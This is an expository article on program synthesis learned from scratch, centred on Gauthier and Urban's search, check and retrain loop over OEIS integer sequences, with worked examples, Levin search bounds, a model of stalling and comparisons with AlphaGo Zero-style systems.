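# Program synthesis from random initial programs by a search, check and retrain loop

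## The loop and its parts, with a worked example

Program synthesis means automatically finding a program that meets a given specification, such as a list of outputs it must produce. Many synthesis systems learn from code that people have written, but a system can also start without any. It assembles programs at random, runs them, keeps the few that produce a wanted output, and trains a neural network on those. The network then proposes the next batch of programs. This search, check and retrain loop repeats many times, and each full pass is an iteration.

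The best documented case is Gauthier and Urban's work at the Czech Technical University in Prague. *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch* (2022) applies such a loop to a public catalogue of integer sequences. The neural network started with random weights and the first programs were also random, which is what "from scratch" means in this field.

### Why finding a program is hard

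The survey *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) attributes the difficulty of the problem to the size of the program space and the vagueness of users' requests. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance of it. So nearly all working systems search by producing candidate programs and testing them, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. According to the survey, the best tool at the time for finding shorter versions of existing code could explore a space of 10^79 programs, but finding an expert's implementation of MD5, a common hash function, would have meant exploring a space of 10^5943.

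Faster computers have not removed the problem. *Presynthesis* (2026) still treats plain search over a grammar as intractable, and its method tries to discard whole families of incomplete programs at once. The older remedy is to shrink the space before the search begins. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) describes a synthesis problem as a specification and a program space, and a grammar usually defines that space. The review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) calls designing a small special-purpose language the most fundamental way to make synthesis from examples tractable. Designing the language also introduces a human bias, because the designer decides which programs are short.

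Examples specify a program only vaguely, which is easiest to see in spreadsheets. If a user gives Microsoft's FlashFill a single example, "John Smith" turned into "Smith, J.", millions of programs in FlashFill's language will fit it, and most of them will fail on the next name. Twenty or thirty terms of an integer sequence narrow the choice much more, but the list is still finite, so different programs can fit it.

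### The encyclopedia and the language

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a searchable database that Neil Sloane began in 1964. Each entry has a number starting with A and gives a sequence's opening terms and a description in English, often with formulas, references and computer programs. According to the OEIS, anyone may propose a sequence, and about 130 editors review the proposals. Moreira and Stubbs (2026) report in *Sequencelib* that the collection has more than 390,000 sequences and gains about 10,000 a year. Gauthier and Urban used the March 2022 copy, which held 351,663. Each of these sequences is a target for their system, and the target consists only of the listed terms.

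To limit the influence of what they themselves knew about the encyclopedia, they gave the system a deliberately bare language of fourteen symbols.

| Form | Value |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | the constants |
| x, y | the variables |
| a + b, a − b, a × b, a div b, a mod b | integer arithmetic; div gives the quotient and mod the remainder |
| cond(a, b, c) | b if a ≤ 0, otherwise c |
| loop(f, a, b) | uₐ, where u₀ = b and uₙ = f(uₙ₋₁, n) |
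| loop2(f, g, a, b, c) | uₐ, where u₀ = b, v₀ = c, uₙ = f(uₙ₋₁, vₙ₋₁) and vₙ = g(uₙ₋₁, vₙ₋₁) |
| compr(f, a) | the a-th smallest m ≥ 0 for which f(m, 0) ≤ 0, counting from a = 0 |

The meaning of `x` and `y` depends on where they appear. At the outermost level, `x` is the input to the program. Inside a function that `loop` repeats, `x` is the running value and `y` is the number of the current step. Inside `loop2`, `x` and `y` are both running values, and there is no step counter.

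The program loop2(x + y, x, x, 0, 1) computes the Fibonacci numbers. Its pair of running values starts at (0, 1) and moves to (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 2), and the first member of each pair is the next Fibonacci number. A less obvious use of loop2 is to store a value. The program loop2(x × y, y, x, 1, x) computes x to the power x, and keeps a copy of the input in the second running value because a function inside a loop has no other access to the original input. The program compr(x mod 2, x) lists the even numbers by finding, in turn, each m whose remainder on division by 2 is at most 0. The compr operator makes the language Turing-complete, meaning it can in principle express any computation, though in practice the limits on time and memory matter more.

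Even in a language this small, the number of possible programs grows quickly with size. A program's size here is the number of symbols in it, not counting brackets and commas. There are 5 programs of size one, 150 of size three (six operators that take two arguments, times 25 pairs of arguments), 40,625 of size six and about 676 million of size ten. In the long run, each extra symbol multiplies the count by about 12.5. The solutions that Gauthier and Urban's system eventually collected had an average size of 17.4, and there are on the order of 10^16 programs of size seventeen.

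### The loop in outline

Written out a little more fully than in the original paper, the procedure looks like this:

```
network = random weights
best = empty table                    # one program per solved sequence

repeat:
    programs = search(network, targets)          # generate
    for each program p in programs:
        outputs = run(p, time limit)             # check
        for each sequence s that outputs match:
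            best[s] = the smaller of p and best[s]
    network = train(best)                        # retrain
```

The factorial numbers (1, 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on) are a convenient example for following the search, check and retrain loop. The factorial of n is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the factorial of 0 is 1 by convention. In the language above, loop(x × y, x, 1) computes them. The x in x × y is the running value, while the x in the second argument is the input, which sets the number of steps.

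### Generating: from an empty stack to a program

The system builds a program in reverse Polish notation, where each operator comes after its arguments. It uses a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. Choosing a constant or a variable adds an item to the stack. Choosing an operator removes its arguments from the stack and adds the combined expression. Six choices produce the factorial program.

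| Stack before | Symbol chosen | Stack after |
|---|---|---|
| empty | x | x |
| x | y | x, y |
| x, y | × | x × y |
| x × y | x | x × y, x |
| x × y, x | 1 | x × y, x, 1 |
| x × y, x, 1 | loop | loop(x × y, x, 1) |

The policy guides these choices. It is the probability that the network assigns to each possible next symbol, given the target and the stack so far. In the first iteration the weights are random and the policy carries no information. If every legal symbol were equally likely at every step, this path would have a 1 in 196,625 chance of coming up on each attempt. That number is the product of the numbers of legal symbols at the six steps (5, 5, 11, 5, 11 and 13). A computer can make enough attempts to find a program of size six this way, but most programs of size seventeen would take too many, which is why the network is trained.

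The system builds its programs together in a search tree whose root is the empty stack. From the root it follows symbols according to the policy until it reaches a stack that the tree does not yet contain, adds that stack as a new branch, and returns to the root. In the main run, each search lasted ten minutes and had one randomly chosen target, and each iteration consisted of 160 searches on 16 processor cores. Much of the set-up follows AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program and the immediate predecessor of AlphaZero.

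When a search ends, every program and fragment built along the way goes on to the next phase. The path in the table therefore produces other programs besides the factorial one. The symbol x by itself is a program that outputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the symbol 1 by itself is a program that always outputs 1. The fragments y and x × y are discarded because y has no value outside a loop.

### Checking: one run against the whole encyclopedia

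The checker runs each candidate and compares its output with the targets. On input 0, the factorial program takes no steps and returns its starting value, 1. On input 1, it multiplies 1 by 1. On input 4, it takes four steps, and the running value starts at 1 and becomes 1, 2, 6 and then 24. The outputs for inputs 0 to 4 are therefore 1, 1, 2, 6 and 24.

A program has to reproduce all 23 terms in the OEIS entry *Factorial numbers* (A000142), the last of which has 22 digits, so matching five is not enough. Gauthier and Urban allowed 50 microseconds for the first term and another 50 for each further one, or a millisecond for twenty terms. The checker also stops any program that produces a number above 10^285 in absolute value, a bound slightly higher than the largest number in OEIS.

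The time limit affects what the system can learn. In the main run, the system found a correct test for whether a number is prime, a variant of an eighteenth-century theorem about factorials. Wrapping that test in compr gives a program that lists the primes. The checker rejected this correct program because it was too slow, so it never became a training example.

The follow-up paper, *Alien Coding* (2023), arranges the encyclopedia as a tree of sequences to avoid comparing each program's outputs with several hundred thousand entries one by one. Entries with the same opening terms share a path from the root and branch at the first term where they differ. The checker moves one step along the tree with each new output. The factorial program's first outputs, 1, 1, 2, also match the Catalan numbers, a sequence from combinatorics that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. Its next output is 6, which rules out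 the Catalan numbers. If no branch matches the next output, the checker can abandon the program immediately. If the path reaches the last listed term of an entry, the program is a verified solution for that entry, which means it matches every listed term but isn't proven correct for all inputs. A short entry can end partway along the path of a longer one, so a single run can solve more than one target.

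### Keeping the smallest program

Many programs solve the same target. For example, adding 0 to the end of the factorial program increases its size from six to eight without changing its output. Gauthier and Urban keep only the smallest program for each sequence, following Occam's razor. A fixed ordering of programs breaks ties, such as the one between the original factorial program and loop(y × x, x, 1), which also computes the factorials and is the same size.

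*Alien Coding* keeps both the smallest and the fastest program for each sequence, and these are often different. For the triangular numbers 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch* (Gauthier and Urban, 2025) gives loop(x + y, x, 0) as the smallest program the system found and (x × x + x) div 2 as the fastest. The first has six symbols and adds the numbers from 1 to x one at a time. The second has seven symbols and does the same amount of arithmetic however large x is. A system that kept only the smallest program would discard the second one.

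### Training: six examples from one program

Each row of the factorial table, read from left to right, is a training example. The network receives the target 1, 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on, together with the stack before the choice, and learns to predict the symbol chosen. For example, given the factorials and a stack holding x × y and x, the correct symbol is 1. A solution of size six yields six training examples.

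Every other symbol counts as wrong for that target and that stack. This is stricter than necessary. A builder that starts with y instead of x can still produce loop(y × x, x, 1), a correct factorial program, but the training examples mark y as a mistake because the tie-break kept the other version.

The network in the first system is a tree neural network. It has a small block of weights for each symbol and computes a list of 64 numbers for an expression from the lists for its parts, so its structure follows the structure of the program. It receives the target sequence in a rather rough form. It reads only the first sixteen terms, digit by digit, and any number above a million is replaced with a single symbol for "big". The factorials, for example, become ten exact values followed by six "bigs". In this form, 91.6 percent of the sequences in the encyclopedia can still be distinguished from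 one another.

The same weights serve all targets, so training on an example from the factorials also changes the probabilities for sequences that the system has not solved. The policy could come to favor a few patterns. To keep the search varied, Gauthier and Urban add noise in half of the searches, where each symbol's probability is nine tenths the network's prediction and one tenth random.

*Alien Coding* replaces the tree network with neural machine translation. The sequence is the text to translate, and the program is its translation. Each of the fourteen symbols is written as a letter, so the factorial program becomes J B K F L K, which is the table read from the bottom up. The generating phase now writes out whole programs instead of growing a tree of stacks, but the cycle of generating, checking and retraining stays the same.

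### Learning from programs that miss

Suppose a search for the factorials goes wrong at the second step and puts 2 on the stack where y should be. If the remaining choices are the same, the result is loop(x × 2, x, 1), which outputs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. It fails as a factorial program on input 1, where it gives 2 instead of 1. But in the tree of sequences, the path 1, 2, 4, 8 leads to A000079, the powers of two, so the checker records a verified solution for that entry. The program still yields six training examples, each labeled 1, 2, 4, 8 instead of 1, 1, 2, 6.

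This is hindsight relabelling, which uses a program that missed its intended target as a training example for another target that it happens to meet. The idea comes from robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compare it to a hockey player who shoots wide of the net on the right. The shot would have been a goal if the net had been further to the right, and the player can learn from that. They first tried the idea on a toy problem, in which a program has to turn one string of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time and gets credit only for an exact match. A standard learning method managed strings of up to 13 digits. With relabelling it managed 50 digits, a length at which there are about 10^15 possible strings, too many to find the right one by chance. Andrychowicz and colleagues also point out that the goals in the relabelled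 examples start easy and automatically get harder as the learner improves.

The version for integer sequences can use fewer of its attempts for training. For a robot arm, any place where the object ends up can serve as a goal after the fact, so every attempt is usable. With sequences, the system discards any program that outputs a list of numbers not found in the encyclopedia.

Relabelling accounts for a good part of what the system finds, even after the network has had some training. In the first iteration, the policy ignores the target, so any solution is found by chance. In the last iteration of the main run, 160 searches with one target each produced solutions for 187 sequences that the system had not solved before, so at least 27 of those sequences were not the target of any search.

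### What people still supply

Gauthier and Urban describe their system as working "without human-written training examples", which is accurate as far as programs are concerned. The encyclopedia's entry for the factorials includes short programs in Haskell, Python, Scala and several other languages, but the loop doesn't use them, the English descriptions or the formulas. The training phase is still ordinary supervised learning, with a correct answer attached to every example. Those answers come from the system's own checked programs.

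People supply the target sequences, and the encyclopedia's editors accept only those that are well-defined and of general interest. A collection selected this way has many entries with short explanations, and it ranges from the trivial (all ones, the counting numbers) to sequences that nobody knows how to compute quickly. The loop needs the trivial ones because it starts from random programs. If all of the several hundred thousand targets had been hard, the first iteration would probably have found no solutions, leaving nothing to train on.

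The language has only fourteen symbols, but the choice of those symbols builds in a lot of human knowledge. For example, the factorial program is short because loop has a built-in step counter. Without loop, the program would need to include its own counter, as in loop2(x × y, y + 1, x, 1, 1), which has ten symbols instead of six. There are more than 16,000 times as many programs of size ten as of size six, so the designers made the factorials much easier for a random search to find by including a loop that counts.

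People also chose the checker and the selection rule. They set the 50-microsecond limit that shut out the prime-listing program, and they decided that the loop should learn from small programs. Gauthier and Urban tuned such settings over several shorter runs, keeping the values with which the loop solved the most sequences. Those runs used the same encyclopedia as the main run, so although the main run started again from random weights, they had already fitted its settings to the targets.

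## What theory predicts about progress and stalling

Random search would eventually find any program in Gauthier and Urban's language, but each extra symbol makes the search more than ten times longer. Computer scientists have known since 1973 how search time depends on the probability of choosing the right program. It is harder to determine whether training on solved targets raises that probability for unsolved ones, and the proofs that address this question rest on strong assumptions.

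### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method for any problem whose answers are easy to check. It runs every possible program side by side, giving a program of l bits a fraction 2^−l of the computing time, so each extra bit halves the share. If a program of l bits finds a solution, and running it and checking its answer takes t steps, the whole search takes at most about 2^l × t steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives this bound. With a 10-bit program and t = 1,000, the bound is about a million steps. With a 20-bit program and t = 10, it is about ten million, so the search would finish with the shorter, slower program.

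*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2002) describes how to run the search in phases on a real computer. Each phase has a time limit T and runs each program q for at most P(q) × T steps, where P can be any probability distribution over programs. If no program works, the search doubles T and starts over. About half the total time goes to the last phase, so starting over only about doubles the search time. The time needed to find q is roughly its running time divided by P(q). A distribution that gives high probability to the right programs therefore makes the search fast, so it makes sense to learn one.

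Levin's method is optimal only in the sense that the factor 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem. The big catch, according to Levin (2022) in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, is that every wasted bit in a program doubles the search time. Schmidhuber quotes him as saying that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." The method also needs a fast checker, as Marcus Hutter points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. But it doesn't need a fixed time limit per program, so given long enough, it would have accepted the slow prime-listing program that Gauthier and Urban's checker rejected.

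### The same bound for a learned policy

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted Levin's idea to search trees. In program synthesis, each node of the tree is a partial program, and expanding it means listing every symbol that could come next. The policy gives each node a probability π, the product of the probabilities of the choices leading to it. Levin tree search always expands the node with the smallest ratio of depth to probability. It reaches a solution after at most d/π expansions, where d and π are the solution's depth and probability and the root has depth 1. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, count the root as depth 0, which makes the bound 1 + d/π.

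The proof is short. When the search reaches a solution of cost c = d/π, where d is its depth and π its probability, every node it has expanded has a cost of at most c. The depth of each end point of the explored tree is therefore at most c times its probability. The probabilities of the end points sum to at most 1, so their depths sum to at most c, and the tree can't have many more than c nodes.

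Ranking nodes by probability alone does not guarantee that a search will find a solution. Orseau and colleagues construct a tree in which one branch is an endless chain of nodes, each with probability 1/2. A search that always takes the most probable node follows this chain forever and never tries a solution of probability 1/4 in the other branch.

For a language of fourteen symbols, the bound works out as follows.

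| | 6-symbol program | 17-symbol program |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if each symbol has 1/14 | 1 in 7,529,536 | 1 in 3 × 10^19 |
| Most expansions needed | 45,177,217 | 5 × 10^20 |
| Probability if each correct symbol has 1/2 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 131,072 |
| Most expansions needed | 385 | 2,228,225 |

The uniform rows assume that all fourteen symbols are equally likely at every step. Ruling out illegal symbols makes a legal program more probable, which is why the factorial program's chance was as high as 1 in 196,625 in the earlier example. Raising one symbol's probability from 1/14 to 1/2 makes the program seven times more probable. Doing this for six symbols makes it about 118,000 times more probable, and doing it for seventeen makes it about 2 × 10^14 times more probable.

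Because the symbols' probabilities are multiplied, one bad prediction can also make a program very improbable under an otherwise good policy. If sixteen of a program's seventeen symbols each have probability 1/2 and the other has probability 1 in 10,000, the program's probability drops to 1 in 655 million. Orseau and colleagues guard against this in the 2023 paper by mixing the policy with a uniform distribution, which gets a weight of one thousandth. With fourteen symbols to choose from, this would give each one at least a 1 in 14,000 chance.

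In general, a cleverer search order can't make up for a poor policy. Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, prove an almost matching lower bound: for any policy and any search method, some trees require expanding nearly this many nodes. But extra information can help. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, use clues that the search may be on the right path to restart it from promising nodes. With q well-placed restarting points, a search of T steps shrinks in the best case to about q × T^(1/q). Three such points could cut 10^18 steps to a few million. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, train a model to choose the restarting points. The OEIS checker provides little such information, because it gives no partial credit for a program that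 is nearly right.

Gauthier and Urban's search is not Levin tree search, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly. For a system that samples programs from the policy, Orseau and colleagues' 2018 paper shows that the expected number of expansions is at most the maximum depth divided by the combined probability of all solutions within that depth. This helps when a target has many solutions. For example, both versions of the factorial program add to the combined probability, even though one of them counts as a mistake under the training data.

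### What the training step optimises

Suppose the stored program for a solved target s consists of the symbols a₁ to a_d. With the log loss that is standard for such networks, training minimises

−Σₛ Σⱼ log π(aⱼ | s, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁) = −Σₛ log π(programₛ | s).

The two sides are equal because the logarithms of the step probabilities add up to the logarithm of the whole program's probability. Training therefore adjusts the network weights to make the stored solutions as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood estimation on the successful programs, without using the failed ones.

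The cross-entropy method, an older optimisation technique, works the same way. It draws samples from a distribution, keeps the best-scoring ones, fits the distribution to them by maximum likelihood and draws again. If the score is pass or fail, the best samples are those that pass.

Policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust a policy to increase its average reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, the average reward on a target is the success probability p, and its gradient is

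∇p = E[reward × ∇ log π(program)] = p × E[∇ log π(program) | success].

Failures have zero reward, so they drop out and the update again makes successful programs more likely. But the factor p gives little weight to targets that the system rarely solves, whereas a loop that stores one program per target weights all targets equally. Orseau and Lelis instead train on the search-time bound, the sum of d/π over the solutions. Orseau and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that this differs from maximum likelihood.

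Suppose there are two six-symbol solutions, one with probability 1 in 10 and the other 1 in a million. To illustrate the difference, the table shows how much each objective changes when one of these probabilities doubles.

| Objective | 1 in 10 doubles | 1 in a million doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | +0.1 | +0.000001 |
| Log-likelihood | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Sum of d/π | −30 | −3,000,000 |

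None of these objectives directly uses a target that has no solution yet, so the policy can improve on such a target only through the shared network weights.

Alternating search and training is known as expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) applied to the board game Hex. A slow tree search is the expert and a fast network is the apprentice. The network learns to imitate the search, and its predictions then guide the next search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes this as approximate policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning scheme, and describes AlphaZero in the same terms. Program search differs in that it may run for ten minutes without finding a program that solves its target, whereas a board game search can suggest a better move in any position for the network to learn from.

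### A model of stalling

A simple model shows when this becomes a problem. Suppose that in each iteration the system draws N independent programs for every unsolved target, and that each draw solves target i with probability pᵢ. The chance of solving the target at least once is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N, and the expected number of new solutions is

Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N].

With N = 1,000, the system almost certainly solves a target with pᵢ = 1/100 but has only a 1 percent chance of solving one with pᵢ = 1/100,000. When pᵢ is far below 1/N, the chance is close to N × pᵢ.

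Progress on a small collection of targets practically stops once every remaining pᵢ is far below 1/N. Progress on a large collection can continue at these probabilities. If 200,000 unsolved targets each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being solved per iteration, one iteration solves about 200 of them. Progress stops only when N times the sum of the pᵢ is well below one. Hindsight relabelling delays the stall further, and in the first iteration every program drawn counts as an attempt at every target.

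Without retraining, the system would solve the easy targets first and then slow down. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that progress follows a power law in the number of samples exactly when the success probabilities have a power-law distribution near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses the formula above to derive the same behavior, with the share of targets still unsolved after N samples shrinking like N^−α for some exponent α. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that halving this share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, which is 4 times as many for α = 1/2 and 16 times as many for α = 1/4. More samples never help with targets whose success probability is exactly zero. These papers are about language models, but their mathematics uses only the success probabilities.

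Retraining can change the probabilities. With a uniform policy over fourteen symbols and N = 10 million, the six-symbol factorial program has roughly a three in four chance of appearing in the first iteration. A program for the factorials plus one, loop(x × y, x, 1) + 1, has eight symbols and a probability of 1 in 1.5 billion, so its chance per iteration is 0.7 percent.

Now suppose that training on the factorials raises the probability of each of the first six symbols to 1/2, for the new target as well, while the last two stay at 1/14. The longer program's probability rises to 1 in 12,544, and the next iteration will almost certainly find it.

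Learning one solution can make another harder to find. A third target might also need a program of eight symbols, none of them the one that training has made more likely. If the thirteen other symbols share the remaining half of the probability equally, each has a probability of 1/26. The program's probability then falls to 1 in 209 billion, and the chance of finding it in an iteration drops from 0.7 to 0.005 percent. The drop may be smaller for a network that can tell the targets apart.

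Over several iterations the differences become large. Suppose N is 1,000 and there are three levels of 100 targets each, with success probabilities of 1 in 100 (easy), 1 in 100,000 (medium) and 1 in 100 million (hard). The table shows the expected total number of solved targets under three assumptions about what happens once the system has solved most of a level.

| After iteration | Harder levels become 1,000 times likelier | No effect on other levels | Harder levels become 10 times less likely |
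|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 201 | 102 | 101 |
| 3 | 300 | 103 | 101 |
| 10 | 300 | 110 | 102 |

The three runs are identical in the first iteration, so early success reveals nothing about whether the loop will keep going.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this model directly in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models on 9 million scripted puzzle games, in which a key usually opens a chest but sometimes only a hammer will. For the most reliable chests, switching to the hammer is the better choice after the key has failed twice. They varied how often the scripts showed this switch, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for winning. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same puzzle, so the model learns the switch from them only if at least one attempt uses it and wins.

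Before training, they added up the chance of such a success over all groups in the run, which is the sum in the model above. A run with about 35 expected successful groups had even odds of learning to switch. With 10 such groups expected, one run in ten learned it, and with 80, nine in ten did. The outcome was usually all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine tested rules, 53 learned it for all of them and 19 learned it for some.

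When the scripts showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training reduced the switch's small initial probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. With four or eight times the budget at the 1 in 232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. The earlier runs at that level therefore failed because they had too few attempts, not because of a hard limit. The figure of 35 depends on the learning rate and model size, so it doesn't carry over to program synthesis. A loop that stores every solution and trains on it repeatedly may well need fewer successes.

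### Earlier designs and their task sequences

Schmidhuber traces the idea of learning the distribution in Levin's search to Ray Solomonoff's papers of 1986 and 1989. Solomonoff wanted a machine to solve a series of problems and use each solution to update the probabilities that guide its search for the next. His measure of difficulty, the conceptual jump size, is the time needed to run and test a solution divided by its current probability. A good teacher would choose problems with jump sizes small enough for the machine to solve them.

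Schmidhuber and colleagues built a version of this in the 1990s, called adaptive Levin search. Whenever the search solved a problem, the system raised the probability of the successful program by a fixed learning rate and lowered the probabilities of the alternatives. It solved some tasks that the reinforcement learning methods of the time could not. But Schmidhuber warned of overfitting, where a change that suits problem 1 can slow down the search for a solution to problem 2. This is the risk in the last column of the table above.

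His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver does not use a learning rate. It stores each successful program permanently, and later programs can call it or copy and edit it. For every new task, it spends half the search time on extensions of the latest successful program and half on fresh programs. If the old solutions are useless, this split at most doubles the search time. Ignoring hardware overhead, the practical version takes at most eight times as long as an ideal search with the same starting probabilities and stored code.

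Schmidhuber tested his system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The system first learned to write k ones followed by k twos, for k up to 30, which took about a third of a day. Within a few more days, it found a program that solved the puzzle for any number of disks up to 30. Solving it for 30 disks takes more than a billion moves. The solution to the first task made the search for this program about 1,000 times faster. Schmidhuber chose that first task, however, and the system can't generate its own tasks. He acknowledges that solving a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer than attacking the final task alone.

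The bootstrap method in *Bootstrap Learning of Heuristic Functions* (Arfaee, Zilles and Holte, 2010) is closer to the search, check and retrain loop. It learns a heuristic, an estimate of how far a puzzle position is from the goal. It starts with a weak heuristic and tries to solve each puzzle in a set within one second. It then trains a small neural network on the solutions and tries the unsolved puzzles again. If an iteration solves too few new puzzles, the time limit doubles, up to 512 seconds. On the 15-puzzle, where numbered tiles slide around a 4 × 4 grid, training on 500 puzzles took 11 minutes and made the search more than 4,000 times faster. The solutions were 4.5 percent longer than the shortest possible.

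Doubling the time limit is a sensible response to a stall, since it raises N when the pᵢ are too small. Gauthier and Urban's main run kept its search time fixed. Arfaee and colleagues also create easier puzzles by walking backwards from the goal when a heuristic solves nothing at all. Their method relies on puzzles of intermediate difficulty to get from easy ones to hard ones, though they say they have no proof that these are strictly necessary.

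### Convergence results and their assumptions

*h1* (2025) considers a task with many steps where the learner gets a reward only if every step is right. If each of 17 steps succeeds half the time, the learner gets a reward once in 131,072 attempts on average, and the training signal shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. The paper proves that if the learner masters shorter versions first, the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with length. The proof assumes that each step starts with a reasonable chance of success, that learning doesn't slow down too sharply as the learner nears perfect accuracy on a step, and that someone supplies the shorter versions.

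*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks can provide this easy-to-hard order by itself. How training progresses depends on the ratio between the lengths of neighboring difficulty levels. If the ratio is small, the system is still learning from one level when the next comes within reach, so progress is steady. If it is large, training goes through long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. The researchers saw both patterns when they trained models on multiplication with different mixtures of digit lengths.

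The proof covers a one-layer transformer that already performs each single step perfectly and only has to learn how to combine the steps. It also assumes that a wrong route almost never leads to the right answer. Integer sequences satisfy neither condition well, because a random network starts with no skills and many different programs can match the same listed terms. The encyclopedia's editors also didn't choose entries to increase evenly in difficulty, so large gaps in difficulty are quite possible.

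When wrong routes sometimes earn a reward, the outcome of training can depend on the initial model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a two-symbol example in which a model that initially chooses the correct step too rarely provably gets stuck, learning an inferior route that works some of the time.

The learning method matters too. In the 2023 paper, Orseau and colleagues replaced the neural network in Levin tree search with a simpler model for which the search-time loss is convex, so training has no false minima to get stuck in. This lets them prove that, on a given series of solutions, the learner's total loss approaches that of the best fixed settings. They caution that the guarantee may not strictly carry over to the bootstrap loop, where learning also affects which solutions the system finds. The guarantee also doesn't imply that the system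 will solve more problems. In their experiments, however, the simpler model solved every test puzzle with 24 sliding tiles, while the earlier neural network solved 0.9 percent with the same number of training puzzles and the same initial search budget.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies a model retrained repeatedly on its own output after a verifier has filtered it. Over many rounds, the estimate converges to the verifier's "knowledge center", roughly the answer the verifier is biased towards. Without the filter, nothing pulls the estimate towards a fixed answer. The theorem requires a supply of verified samples that doesn't shrink from round to round, but a stalled synthesis loop has run out of new ones. Even if the result carried over to programs, the loop would converge to the checker's standard, which in the OEIS work is only agreement with the listed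 terms.

A loop that converges can still have quickly diminishing returns. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained for two rounds on its own verified answers, and the researchers repeated the process four times. In every run, the model improved less in the second round than in the first. On average, the second gain was about a quarter of the first on easy problems and a little over half on hard ones. Two rounds are too few to show where the gains would end.

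### Why no test can certify the shortest program

No general test can determine whether a program that Gauthier and Urban's system keeps is the smallest for its sequence. Ruling out a smaller program requires knowing what it outputs, and some programs run for a very long time or forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

No test can decide, for every program, whether it is a shortest program for its output. Suppose such a test existed. A small program could then go through all programs longer than a million symbols, test each until one passes, run that one and print its output. Some program must pass, because there are infinitely many possible outputs and only finitely many programs of a million symbols or fewer. The small program would therefore print an output whose shortest program has more than a million symbols, although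 it is itself far shorter. This is a contradiction, so the test can't exist.

The argument depends on programs having unlimited time. Levin's measure of complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which he notes makes the measure computable. With a fixed time limit like Gauthier and Urban's, one can prove that a program is the smallest by running every smaller one until it finishes or hits the limit. *The program is still there* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Brandt that no linear-time algorithm can decide Levin's measure, which rules out only the fastest shortcuts. For a solution of size seventeen, the check would cover on the order of 10^15 smaller programs. At a millisecond each, this would take a single processor core about 30,000 years, though the same pass would work for every sequence in the encyclopedia.

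## Systems that treat program writing as a game

Gauthier and Urban modelled their loop on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Three other systems, AlphaNPI, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, follow AlphaGo Zero more closely. They treat program writing as a one-player game in which each step of the program is a move and the player wins by writing a correct program. A one-player game has no opponent to make the task harder as the learner improves, so each system needed a substitute.

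### The AlphaGo Zero cycle

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had first learned to imitate human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and the rules of Go and used no human games. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the winner.

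Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This is Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N).

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path.

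Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After 16 simulations, the search has tried A 12 times with an average value of −0.2, and B four times with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, A scores −0.2 + 0.8 × 4/13, or about 0.05, and B scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 4/5, or 0.66. The next simulation therefore tries B. If the averages stay the same, B will end up with about 97 percent of the 1,600 simulations, even though the network gave A the higher probability.

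The program picks its move according to these shares and plays on until the game ends. Each position then becomes a training example with two labels, the search's shares π and the final result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights, where v is the network's value and p its move probabilities. In the example, this pushes the network from 80 percent for A towards 97 percent for B. The next search starts from better guesses and so produces better labels.

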